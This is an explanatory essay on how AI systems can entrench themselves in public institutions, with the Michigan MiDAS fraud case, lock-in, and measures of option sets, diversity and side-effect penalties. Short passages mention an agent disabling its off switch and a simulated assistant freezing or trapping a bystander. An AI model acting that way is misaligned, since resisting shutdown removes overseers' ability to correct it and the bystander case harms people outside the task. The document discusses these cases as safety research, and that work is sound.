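Research on other methods also carries risks. A method that worked very well could let new developers reach the frontier. If it also needed very few chips, governments could no longer limit dangerous training by controlling the chip supply. Funders could reduce these risks by testing new methods at a small scale and agreeing on safety checks before anyone scales the methods up.

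## AI rules and public bodies that become hard to change

A public body that has built its rules, budget and staffing around an AI system may be unable to switch to a good alternative. *Entrenchment* is the protection of a rule or institution against later change. It can come from law, as when a constitution requires a two-thirds vote for any amendment, or from the number of people who depend on the arrangement.

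### Why political arrangements last

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson applied Arthur's idea of increasing returns to government. When a legislature creates a programme, people learn the skills it needs and form relationships around it, and these commitments make the programme harder to leave. Pierson writes about social actors in general, but the argument applies to officials too. A caseworker who has spent ten years learning a benefits code, for example, has good reason to dislike a new one.

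Groups that gain from a rule also organise to defend it. Organising is hardest at the start, so a group that has become established tends to last. Pierson cites research by Theda Skocpol on American voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled a substantial share of the population, usually at least 1 per cent. Of the 40 founded before 1900, ten were still that large a century or more later, which is impressive, although most of the others had shrunk.

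A group in power can rewrite the rules in its own favour, so a small advantage grows and its opponents can lose the ability to compete. People who expect to lose may stop trying, and open conflict then becomes rare where power is most unequal. So a legislature that hears no complaints about an AI system shouldn't assume that everyone is happy with it.

Liebowitz and Margolis argued that the owner of a better technology can profit by promoting it. A better benefits law has no owner with that incentive. Voters also find it hard to tell which part of a failing programme is at fault. Politicians face the drawbacks of changing a law before the next election, while their successors get most of the benefit. In 1981, an adviser asked Ronald Reagan's budget director to deal with the state pension system's long-term finances. The director declined to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem"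 in 2010.

A government can sometimes order everyone to switch at once, as Sweden did when it changed to driving on the right, but Pierson warns against overstating this power. When Britain adopted metric units, switching was fairly cheap and the main difficulty was coordination. A government that first had to rehire thousands of examiners would find switching much harder.

### How Michigan automated findings of fraud

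Michigan's unemployment agency handed decisions to software, although it used an older kind of automation rather than a modern AI model.

By 2010 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, and auditors found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). The agency commissioned an automated system, MiDAS, partly to catch fraud and raise revenue. Bridge Magazine reported that the agency laid off 400 people, a third of its workforce, the year before the $47 million system started.

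From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency let MiDAS decide fraud cases without human involvement, including some dating back to 2007. Findings of fraud rose from 7,164 in 2013 to 23,385 in 2014. The state typically demanded a penalty of four times the original sum and took money from people's wages and tax refunds. A later internal review found that the agency had falsely accused nearly 21,000 people, 93 per cent of the cases reviewed.

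Many of the errors came from missing records. The agency had moved its files from a thirty-year-old mainframe. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes evidence that some data disappeared or became so corrupted that even the old system could no longer reproduce it. In one case, a supervisor sent an appeal back because nobody could re-create the agency's original decision for a hearing. MiDAS also could not read documents that staff had scanned into a separate program, so it missed evidence claimants had faxed in. By September 2014, cases carried over from the old system made up a third of the agency's workload.

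In August 2015 the agency began requiring a person to verify every finding of fraud. It evidently still had staff who could judge a case, so the option of human decisions had shrunk but not disappeared. Replacing the system took far longer. Experts interviewed for Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) said MiDAS was a big source of the agency's problems during the pandemic. The agency chose a replacement in 2022, at a projected cost of more than $78 million over ten years, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace aging computer system* (2022). According to a later announcement, *Employers can get an early look at UIA's upcoming computer system* (2025), the benefits part was scheduled for the summer of 2026, nearly eleven years after the agency stopped letting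 MiDAS decide alone. The layoffs may not be the main reason for this delay, since the agency also changed leaders several times and had to deal with the pandemic.

Denmark had similar trouble. Its tax authority suspended automated debt collection in September 2015 because of faults in its software, according to the Danish Debt Collection Agency's *In case of debt collection errors*. The state auditor, Rigsrevisionen, found that the authority had moved staff from other work to do steps by hand. Lincoln Daily News reported that Denmark had cut 4,000 tax jobs from 2006 onwards to save money and then decided to add 2,000 people. The cuts left the authority with fewer people to do manual work, but automation cannot explain all of them because they began seven years before the software.

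### When a state needs its citizens less

Michigan's claimants could appeal to human judges and sue the state. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how citizens could lose that kind of power over the state as a whole:

1. Governments depend on citizens for taxes, for work and for soldiers and police. This has given even undemocratic governments a reason to educate people and avoid provoking them too far.
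2. As AI does more of the work, more tax comes from the profits it generates and less from wages. AI also takes over much of the policing, fighting and administration.
3. A government then loses less by ignoring its citizens or cutting back their rights.
4. Citizens who object have little leverage. A strike achieves nothing if machines do the work, there are fewer officials who might refuse an order, and surveillance can stop a protest before it starts. Elections may continue, but politicians rely on AI to draft laws and even to tell them what the law is.

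In the last step, people may want change as much as ever but lack the means to bring it about, so they have lost an option in the sense used here. Kulveit and colleagues think one natural remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, could make the problem worse, because citizens would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them.

Their main evidence is the history of states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Kulveit put the claim fairly cautiously, saying that states which do not need their citizens are "less likely to be democratic". But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Similarly, most pensioners do no paid work and none will be called up to fight, yet politicians court them because they vote. These examples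 suggest that strong institutions can survive a good deal of economic dependence. They are weaker evidence about a state that needs almost nobody, since no such state has ever existed.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts treat technology as the driving force and leave out the people who would resist it. He says that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes matters worse and depicts a society sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, people would interpret what was happening, form movements and fight over it, and society's path could branch or reverse. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology as an open door that people still have to decide whether to walk through.

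The Michigan case partly supports Jedlička, since lawyers, judges and journalists resisted and the agency changed course. However, he is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance and explain why it might fail. Rules that limit AI cost money, so companies have a reason to evade them, and countries that adopt them may fall behind countries that do not. The judges who threw out Michigan's fraud findings were also human, and if the state had automated the appeals as well, the claimants would have had a much harder time. Opposition is therefore likely, but its success may depend on how many such posts people still hold when they need them.

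### Institutions that could outlast their founders

Human institutions change partly because officials retire and their replacements read the old rules differently. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AI could remove this source of change. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work that people do. An institution run by such systems could store an exact record of its founders' aims and keep copies of the record in many places. If a system's aims seemed to drift, the institution could restart an unaltered copy of the system and ask it to judge. It could also have many copies of the system decide separately and follow the majority.

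Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years if somebody learned how to make AGI reliably pursue its intended aims, which nobody can do yet, and if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. They claim only that this would be feasible, not that it is likely. In a comment on their summary, Wei Dai objected that an AI might accept a convincing but mistaken argument, and that it is unclear how an institution could screen out all such arguments. Finnveden broadly agreed for institutions that keep thinking about their aims.

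A milder version could occur without any agreement between world powers. If AI systems handled a benefits office's cases for fifty years under the same instructions, new staff would no longer gradually reinterpret the rules. The rules might then stay fixed until a legislature changed them. This could help claimants who now get different answers from different officials, but updating the rules would depend more on the legislature's ability to act.

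### Whether one generation may bind another

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it but not deplete it. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. He concluded that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because by then most of the people who had agreed to it would be dead. He thought a power of repeal was not enough, since factions and private interests can stop a majority from repealing a law. Pierson's account of politics gives good reason to agree with him on repeal.

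Madison replied the following February that letting laws expire regularly would leave dangerous gaps in government and make property insecure, because nobody could rely on a law that was about to lapse. He pointed out that some debts, such as those from the War of Independence, benefit later generations, who can fairly be asked to help pay them. He also argued that people who leave a law in place have tacitly consented to it. Without tacit consent, he thought, even majority rule would not bind people who joined a society after its founding.

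Madison is persuasive about the practical problems, but leaving a law in place shows tacit consent only if people could feasibly repeal it. Voters who leave a parking regulation alone probably accept it, but keeping an AI system because replacing it would stop benefit payments for a year is much weaker evidence of consent.

### Expiry dates, reviews and fallback procedures

A legislature can follow Jefferson without letting every law lapse. It could let an agency automate decisions for six years, and the permission would then end unless the legislature renewed it. Supporters of the system would have to win a vote to keep it, instead of opponents having to win one to remove it.

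Expiry dates have a mixed record. Under a 1977 law, Texas periodically reviews most of its state agencies and closes them unless the legislature decides to continue them. It has abolished dozens. The US Congress set several surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire in 2005, but then extended them repeatedly. Some lapsed in 2020 when Congress failed to agree on another extension.

Renewal becomes a formality if nothing can replace the system, so legislators need to hear about problems well before the deadline. By April 2014, administrative judges in Michigan were blaming MiDAS for false findings. In May, consultants who mostly praised the system reported that original documents were often missing. The agency didn't stop the automated decisions until August 2015, and nobody outside it had a duty to act on the evidence.

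The law could create that duty by making reviews compulsory. For example, if judges overturned more than one in ten of the automated decisions that people appealed, the law could suspend the system until an independent reviewer had checked it. The reviewer would also need to examine cases at random, because appeals miss people who do not know there is anything to appeal. Michigan often posted its fraud notices to online accounts that claimants had stopped using.

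An agency that wants to be able to switch off its system also needs a tested fallback. It could keep case files in a form that people can read without the system, and have staff decide a small share of cases by hand every year. Suppose an agency handles 100,000 claims a year and a caseworker can decide 1,000. Working without the system would take 100 caseworkers, and deciding 5 per cent of claims by hand takes five. If the system failed and each caseworker could train four recruits every six months, those five would become 25 after six months and 125 after a year. Starting with one caseworker, the agency would need eighteen months to reach 100. With none, it would have to find an outside expert before it could begin training. Real training would be messier, but keeping even a few people in practice would make recovery much faster.

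Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it. That favours modest measures like these, since an agency that decides 5 per cent of its cases by hand still gets most of the savings from automation.

Lawmakers can still loosen or tighten AI rules. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 was due to impose duties on many high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2, 2026. An amending law that took effect on July 27 postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The same law added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

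But the postponement was a weak test of Pierson's argument. The duties had not yet applied, so few people depended on them, and many of the companies they covered wanted more time. A better test would be changing a rule that courts, inspectors and suppliers have worked with for twenty years. The postponement also lets companies build and sell systems for longer before the duties apply, and some of those systems may be hard to change by then.

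### Entrenchment that protects choice

Some entrenched rules keep options open. A constitution that guarantees elections and free speech stops the current majority from silencing future ones. Germany's Basic Law forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. Pierson notes that binding oneself can also bring immediate benefits. A king who gives parliament control of taxation can no longer seize his subjects' earnings at will, so they have more reason to invest. Finnveden and colleagues think some kinds of stability may be crucial to the long-term survival of liberal democracy.

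A strong objection to making everything easy to change is that people could lose important protections. If the right to appeal against an automated decision had an expiry date, for example, a government could remove the right by doing nothing. However, making a rule hard to change can also protect an abuse. The US Constitution originally barred any amendment that would let Congress ban the import of slaves before 1808.

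It makes sense to entrench the means by which people change their institutions, such as elections, access to records and the right to challenge an official decision. Ordinary law can govern most other things, including the use of a particular supplier, model or automated procedure. A constitutional right to a human judge is harder to classify. It would protect defendants from a government that wanted to automate its courts to save money, but it would also bind a later generation that had good evidence that AI judges were fairer. A legislature could slow the removal of this right without preventing it by requiring two votes with an election between them.

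## Measuring the range of options left to successors

Officials can tell a legislature what an automated benefits system costs and how many claims it handles, but they will find it harder to say whether the next legislature will have more or fewer options than this one. Economists have been developing ways to compare opportunity sets since the 1970s, and AI researchers have designed similar measures to stop artificial agents from closing off possibilities by accident. Which of two situations offers more choice often depends on the measure used.

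### Counting options

The simplest method is to count. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that anyone who accepts three plausible axioms, or basic assumptions, has to rank sets this way:

- Two sets with one option each offer equal freedom, because neither offers any choice.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

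Suppose one patient can see a doctor or a nurse, and another can use an app or a phone line. A nurse alone offers as much freedom as a phone line alone, and they stay equal when we add a doctor to each, so a doctor and a nurse offer as much as a doctor and a phone line. A doctor alone also offers as much as an app alone, so when we add a phone line to each, a doctor and a phone line offer as much as an app and a phone line. The two patients therefore have equal freedom. The same steps work for larger sets, so all sets of the same size offer equal freedom. And since a doctor and a nurse offer more than a doctor alone, adding an app to both shows that any three options offer more freedom than any two.

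Pattanaik and Xu themselves called the counting rule naive. The economist Amartya Sen (1991), in *Welfare, Preference and Freedom*, objected that it ignores how good the options are, so a choice among three dreadful things offers as much freedom as a choice among three excellent ones. The rule also ignores how different the options are. A second, almost identical app gives very little to a patient who already has the first and rather more to one who has only a doctor, but the third axiom requires us to treat the two additions alike.

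Economists have tried several ways to improve on counting options. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (1994), in *Ranking Opportunity Sets*, took account of people's preferences among the options as well as the amount of choice. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, compared counting with a rule based on the range the options span. Ryan (2012) says in *Freedom*, a set of slides on this research, that the axioms lead either to a simple rule such as counting or to an underlying structure, such as a scale of how much a person wants each option.

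### What successors might want

David Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, used a structure of this second kind. He imagined someone who must choose a set of options now and will pick one of them later, without yet knowing what they will prefer. For each preference they might turn out to have, we take the best option in the set, and then we average these values by probability:

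value of a set = Σ (probability of a preference) × (value of the best available option under it).

Suppose a town thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its grandchildren will trust AI judges. If they do, they will value an AI court at 10 and a human court at 6. If they do not, they will value the AI court at 2 and the human court at 9. The expected value of leaving only the AI court is 7.6, and of leaving only the human court, 6.9. Leaving both is worth 9.7, because the grandchildren can use whichever they prefer. A second, identical AI court would add nothing. Kreps's method therefore avoids both objections to counting.

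However, somebody has to list successors' possible preferences. If the town overlooks people who distrust AI, it will conclude that the human court is worthless. This is awkward for a principle that Brown Weiss designed so that nobody would have to predict the values of future generations. The probabilities are also hard to determine. Only the product of a preference's probability and its strength affects the result, so a small chance that successors will care a great deal can count the same as a large chance that they will care a little.

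### How different the options are

Martin Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, measured the differences between options instead of asking who might want them. His method needs a distance between each pair. The diversity of a set *S* is

D(S) = max over *i* of [D(S without *i*) + distance from *i* to the nearest option left],

and we can set the diversity of a single option at zero. In practice we build the set up one option at a time, adding each new option's distance from the closest one already there.

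An invented city buys AI services from four suppliers in equal shares. Three use the same base model and are a distance of 0.1 from one another, and each is 0.9 from the fourth. Under Weitzman's method, the fourth supplier and one of the similar three have a diversity of 0.9, and the other two add only 0.1 each, for a total of 1.1. A second city has just two suppliers, 0.9 apart, and scores 0.9. The first city has twice as many suppliers as the second but only about a fifth more diversity.

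In *A Theory of Diversity*, Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe (2002) use weighted attributes instead of distances. They score a set of options by adding up the weights of the attributes that at least one option has. Suppose a benefits office gives a weight of 5 to handling claims cheaply, 4 to explaining decisions in person and 3 to working without the internet. Two AI systems that have only the first attribute score 5 together. One of those systems and a team of caseworkers with the other two attributes score 12. The weights bring back some of Kreps's difficulty, because the formula is the same as his if each attribute stands for a possible successor who wants only that attribute.

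Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, argued that diversity has three parts. Variety is the number of types, balance is how evenly people or resources divide among them, and disparity is how much the types differ. His measure combines them by adding up, over every pair of options, the distance between the two multiplied by their shares:

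D = Σ d_ij × p_i × p_j.

In the first city each supplier has a share of 0.25, so each pair contributes its distance times 0.0625. The three similar pairs contribute a total of 0.01875 and the three unlike pairs 0.16875, for a sum of 0.1875. The second city has one pair, which contributes 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.225.

| City | Number of suppliers | Weitzman's measure | Stirling's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
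| Four equal suppliers, three on one base model | 4 | 1.1 | 0.1875 |
| Two equal, unlike suppliers | 2 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| The same four suppliers, with half the work given to the unlike one | 4 | 1.1 | 0.233 |

The second city scores higher on Stirling's measure because only half its work depends on any one base model, compared with three-quarters in the first city. The first city could keep all its suppliers and still overtake the second by giving more work to the supplier that uses a different base model from the others.

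This makes Stirling's measure useful for judging how much damage a shared fault could do, but less suitable for measuring an opportunity set. If two of the three similar suppliers went out of business and the city split the work equally between the remaining two, the score would rise from 0.1875 to 0.225, although nobody would have gained an option. An agency that decides 5 per cent of its cases by hand and leaves the rest to software at a distance of 0.9 scores only 0.043, even though those few cases may be what allows it to go back to human decisions.

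Weitzman's measure counts only disparity, or how different the options are from one another. Stirling points out that such measures don't distinguish between a species with a healthy population and one with too few members to survive. Applied to skills, the measure would count a skill in full even if only one retired examiner still had it.

The ranking of the two cities also depends on how heavily we weigh balance. Stirling suggests raising the distances and the shares to different powers to see how much this matters. If we leave the distances unchanged and raise the shares to any power below about 0.87, the four-supplier city again scores higher. He offers the formula as a way to explore disagreements, not to give one correct answer. Leydesdorff (2018), in *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, complained that this doesn't settle how to combine variety and balance, and proposed measuring the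 three parts separately, each on a scale from zero to one. Separate figures would be more useful to a legislature, which needs to know whether it has lost suppliers or just come to rely too much on one of them.

### Measures for artificial agents

A robot told to cross a room quickly may break a vase because its designers forgot to tell it not to. Designers cannot list everything a robot should leave alone, so some researchers penalise an agent for closing off possibilities in general. They describe the world as a set of states, each a complete arrangement of everything in it, and work out which states the agent could still bring about.

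In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues proposed a penalty called *relative reachability*. It compares the states an AI agent can reach now with those it could have reached from a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing. If 100 states are reachable from the baseline and the agent makes 20 of them unreachable, the penalty is 0.2. Making other states easier to reach does not reduce it. Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could return to its starting state, so breaking a hundred vases incurred no larger a penalty than breaking one.

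*Attainable utility preservation* uses goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave an agent a list of extra goals and penalised any change in its ability to pursue them:

penalty = Σ |ability to pursue goal *i* after acting − ability after doing nothing|.

The penalty covers gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue the extra goals. An agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, but its designers become less able to correct it. The extra goals can be random, and in simulations as few as five were enough to prevent side effects that nobody had told the agent to avoid. This is probably because actions that ruin one goal tend to ruin many others.

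Empowerment measures how much influence an agent could have. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the channel capacity between the agent's actions and its later perceptions, meaning the most information its actions could carry to those perceptions. In a fully predictable world, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can bring about and tell apart, so eight outcomes give three bits.

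Empowerment resembles counting and has similar faults. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it can stay the same when one possibility replaces another, even if the lost one mattered more. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that it can also grow through influence over things nobody wants to influence. For example, a control panel with 1,000 useless settings provides about ten bits of empowerment, while one that reliably delivers any of four things a person might want provides only two.

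Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, count the goals that people can attain. For each goal a person might have, they estimate the chance that the person would achieve it if they tried, with a deduction for delay. Their measure of one person's power is

log₂ Σ (chance of attaining a goal)²,

so someone who is certain to attain any of eight goals has three bits. Squaring the chances rewards reliability, and two goals with even odds count for half as much as one certain goal. In random simulations, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared a measure of this kind with empowerment and with how much an observer could learn about a person's goal. The measures picked the same best situation only about half the time.

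### From simulated rooms to societies

Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability in small simulated grids and say that the exact calculation is not practical for anything more complex. Faster computers might help, but finding a baseline for a society will be harder.

In one test, a robot passes through a sushi restaurant where a dish is moving towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot takes the dish off the belt, because an eaten meal cannot be put back. A government that judged everything against the world of 2020 would likewise have a reason to stop its citizens from changing how they live. In another test, the baseline is a world where the robot never acted. The robot saves a vase from falling off a belt, collects its reward and then puts the vase back to break, since the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing. For a society, this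 baseline would be a world without AI, and guesses about that world get less reliable every year.

Krakovna and colleagues prefer to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. This comparison misses delayed effects unless someone projects both paths forward. A hospital that stops training radiologists will have just as many next month as it would have had otherwise. By the time the last of them retires, the baseline will already include their absence. The researchers could give their robot a perfect model of its room, but a health ministry would have to forecast decades of retirements and inventions.

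Relative reachability also assumes that one agent will follow the best possible plan. Successors will be millions of people with different aims, who may never agree on a plan even if one exists. Heitzig and Potham avoid this assumption by estimating what people would actually do, mistakes included, but they then have to combine the results for different people. They add them up as

−log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × a person's power),

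where a larger ξ gives more protection to people with little power. If ξ is 3, cutting one person's choice from two certain options to one outweighs any possible gain to seven others who started with two.

The formula gives odd results when we compare generations of different sizes. If everyone has the same power, doubling the number of people lowers the total by one bit, so a larger generation scores worse even though each member has just as many options. An average would avoid this, but adding people with few options would then lower the score, however glad they were to be alive. Heitzig and Potham accept that the measure is likely to raise problems of population ethics when it covers very large groups.

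### What counts as one option

All these measures depend on how somebody has divided up the possibilities. Ryan's slides, like much of the theory, take the list of options as given. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* notes that nobody can count more types than their classification contains. In Stirling's example, an electricity system that runs on lignite, brown coal, oil and gas has four categories but is less diverse than one that runs on coal, nuclear power and renewables. A list of AI products has the same problem, since twenty adapted versions of one open-weight model could count as twenty options or as one.

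Stirling's measure does not change if a supplier splits into two identical companies, because the distance between them is zero. But we still have to decide how far apart the other suppliers are, and that depends on which risk concerns us. For shared errors, we could compare how often the models give the same wrong answers, as Kim and colleagues did. Where each company is based matters more if the concern is that a foreign government might cut off the service. If the first city's four suppliers are in four different countries, and we therefore set all the distances at 0.9, its score rises to 0.3375, well above that of the city with two. A city could reasonably publish both scores.

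Listing ways of living is harder still. Relative reachability averages over every state of the world, and the number of states depends on how much detail we record. Including the colour of every courthouse door adds a vast number of states without giving anyone an option worth having. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, but people not yet born cannot provide that feedback.

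### Permitted and feasible options

A count of what the law permits will overstate what successors can do. Kreps's method can correct for this if we subtract the burden of taking up each option from its value. In the town with two possible courts, suppose the grandchildren may legally have human judges but would first have to rebuild the profession, a burden of 8. For those who distrust AI, the human court is now worth 1 instead of 9, so they will accept the AI court, which is worth 2. The value of the whole set falls from 9.7 to 7.6, the same as if human courts were illegal. If the town keeps a few human judges working and this reduces the burden to 3, the value rises to 8.8.

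Relative reachability can register losses that are slow, not just impossible, to reverse. If each year of waiting takes 5 per cent off an option's value, one that takes ten years to restore counts for about 60 per cent of its full value. But Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out costs other than delay, so it misses losses that are merely too expensive to reverse, as with the tax office that can no longer afford to replace its software.

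Heitzig and Potham's measure comes closest to feasibility, because a right that people rarely manage to use adds very little to the total. The measure also accounts for people picking the wrong option by mistake. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular wrong one. A menu of 5 options is then worth about as much as 3.5 options they could pick without error, and a menu of 19 is worth about 5.3. A menu of 100 is worth only 2.8, because the person so often picks wrongly.

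An option can be feasible for each person without being feasible for everyone at once. In *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (1983) imagined ten people in a locked room with a key that will let only one of them out. Each is free to leave as long as the others stay. Similarly, if a region has one radiologist left, any patient can ask to have a scan read by a human, but the region cannot go back to having humans read all its scans. Surveys of individuals about their own choices would miss this loss.

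### Setting new options against lost ones

Suppose AI removes two of a community's options and adds five. Counting options gives a net gain of three. A measure that works like relative reachability records a loss of two and leaves out the five additions. One that works like attainable utility preservation penalizes all seven changes.

Ignoring new options would be unfair to the present generation, since conservation of options allows for substitutes. Counting new options as a negative would be worse, because a new vaccine would then count against the people who developed it. (It makes more sense to watch for gains in a supplier's power, since its customers may find it harder to refuse its terms.) A simple net total would also be misleading, because five new ways to make films do not make up for the loss of human courts.

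Kreps's method suggests a better test, which is whether anyone with plausible preferences would find their best available option worse than before. If AI courts replace human judges, people who distrust the AI courts lose little as long as they value a new arbitration service as highly as they valued the judges. But if no new option appeals to them, they are worse off, whatever other people have gained. The test requires only a rough list of preferences that successors might have, without a judgment about which is most likely.

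It also matters who gains options and who loses them. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an AI assistant in small rooms with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to help the user, then measured the bystander's empowerment. In 27 to 96 per cent of the layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and training, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under an assistant that acted at random. The highest figure came from an assistant that tried to infer the user's goal and could freeze the bystander in place. Sometimes the assistant did harm by doing nothing, as when it left the bystander trapped in a corner that the user never needed.

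In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues trained the assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where an assistant devoted to the user had harmed the bystander, the new training helped the bystander in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user achieved less. The researchers weighted the two people equally and say there is no established way to choose the weights. When a government adopts AI to benefit people living now, successors are in a position like the bystander's. The comparison is loose because the simulated bystander was present throughout and the calculation covered only the next three steps.

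### Measuring a generation's legacy

Biologists have measured part of what people today are leaving to later generations. In its *Global Assessment Report on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services* (2019), IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses research on nature, listed "maintenance of options" among 18 contributions that nature makes to people. One of its indicators was phylogenetic diversity, the total length of the branches that connect living species on the evolutionary tree. This indicator is close to Weitzman's measure, and IPBES reported that it had declined over the previous fifty years. Biologists can use it because descent gives them a fairly objective way to measure how different two species are, whereas there is no family tree for ways of running a court.

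The World Bank has a broader measure, but it covers wealth rather than options. *The Changing Wealth of Nations 2021* estimates the money value of the buildings, skills and natural resources of 146 countries. A country can keep its total steady while it cuts down forests and builds offices, much as Brown Weiss's trustee could maintain the fund's value while putting everything into one oil company.

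None of the works on artificial agents described here applies its measure to a real society. Stirling illustrates his measure with habitats and British electricity, but the data are schematic. Applying any of these measures to everything one generation leaves the next would require listing the options, deciding how different they are from each other, and deciding how much weight to give different people. Small changes to the list, the differences or the weights could reverse the result.

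A single public service is much easier to measure. An agency could record what share of its work depends on each base model, how long it would take to move to another supplier, and how many cases its staff could decide next month without the software. It could check the last figure by switching the software off for a day. If it repeated these measurements every few years with the same definitions, its successors could see which alternatives were being lost while there was still time to keep them.

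## What keeping an option open is worth under uncertainty

An agency that knows it is about to lose its last caseworkers still has to decide whether keeping them is worth the money. Planners commonly make such decisions by replacing each uncertain benefit with its average and comparing the totals. Two papers showed that this method is biased towards irreversible steps. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the development of natural areas. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who use this method make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

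Decision-makers err if they ignore what they might learn before they have to decide. *Quasi-option value* is the extra value of not committing yet when better information may arrive in time. Kreps's measure dealt with uncertainty about what people will want, whereas quasi-option value usually concerns uncertainty about what a decision will lead to.

### Whether to dismantle a manual service

Suppose a benefits office can close its manual service and leave every claim to software. Closing it saves 10 this year, in millions of pounds. After that, there is a 60 per cent chance that the software copes well and the office gains another 40, and a 40 per cent chance that it copes badly and the office loses 50. The office cannot rebuild the service. Closing it now is worth

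10 + (0.6 × 40) − (0.4 × 50) = 14.

If the office waits a year, it gives up the 10. If it learns nothing by waiting, it will still close the service afterwards, because the later result is worth 4 on average. But if it finds out how well the software copes, it will close the service only if the software copes well, and waiting is worth 0.6 × 40, or 24. The quasi-option value is the difference between waiting with learning and waiting without it, which is 24 − 4 = 20. Closing now is worth 14, so the office should wait. If it ignored the chance to learn, it would value waiting at only 4 and close the service at once.

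Economists define quasi-option value in different ways. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it as the value of learning if you wait, which is 20 here. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the gain from waiting over the best choice available today, which is 24 − 14 = 10. Either figure leads to the right decision if the office uses it properly. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, treat the larger figure as a tax on the irreversible choice. Subtracting 20 from 14 leaves −6, which is worse than the 4 from waiting before learning is counted. An analyst who has already counted the value of learning should not also apply the tax, because that would count the same benefit twice.

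The answer is sensitive to the assumptions. If there is only a probability *q* that the office will learn anything in the year, waiting is worth 4 + 20*q*, so it beats closing the service only when *q* is above 0.5. If the office is certain to learn but needs two years, and each year of delay costs another 10, closing now and waiting are equally good. They are also equally good if the office could escape the bad result by rebuilding the service for 25. Keeping a few caseworkers actively working could bring the cost of rebuilding below 25, and the office could then close most of the service without waiting.

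These sums treat the office as one decision-maker who lives with all the consequences. If the people who save 10 this year will retire before the software fails, they have a reason to close the service now. Their successors would much rather inherit a choice worth 24 than a result worth 4 on average.

Arrow and Fisher thought that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, though these may still exceed its costs. Few researchers have measured how large the reduction is. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. The effect was much larger in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, where the chance to learn more before deciding was worth over 75 per cent of what they would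 pay for the improvement. Neither study is much help in estimating the effect for AI, where even the probabilities are mostly guesses.

### When learning favours commitment

Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that people who expect to learn more should sometimes commit more now. In one of his examples, a firm buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers later. Suppose the price will be either 0 or 2, with equal odds, and the firm has to quadruple its workers to double its output. An extra machine is then worth twice as much if the firm learns the price before hiring as it is if the firm must hire based on the average price of 1. The informed firm can hire many workers when the price is high, and extra machines make those workers more productive. It therefore spends more on machines, even though it cannot get the money back.

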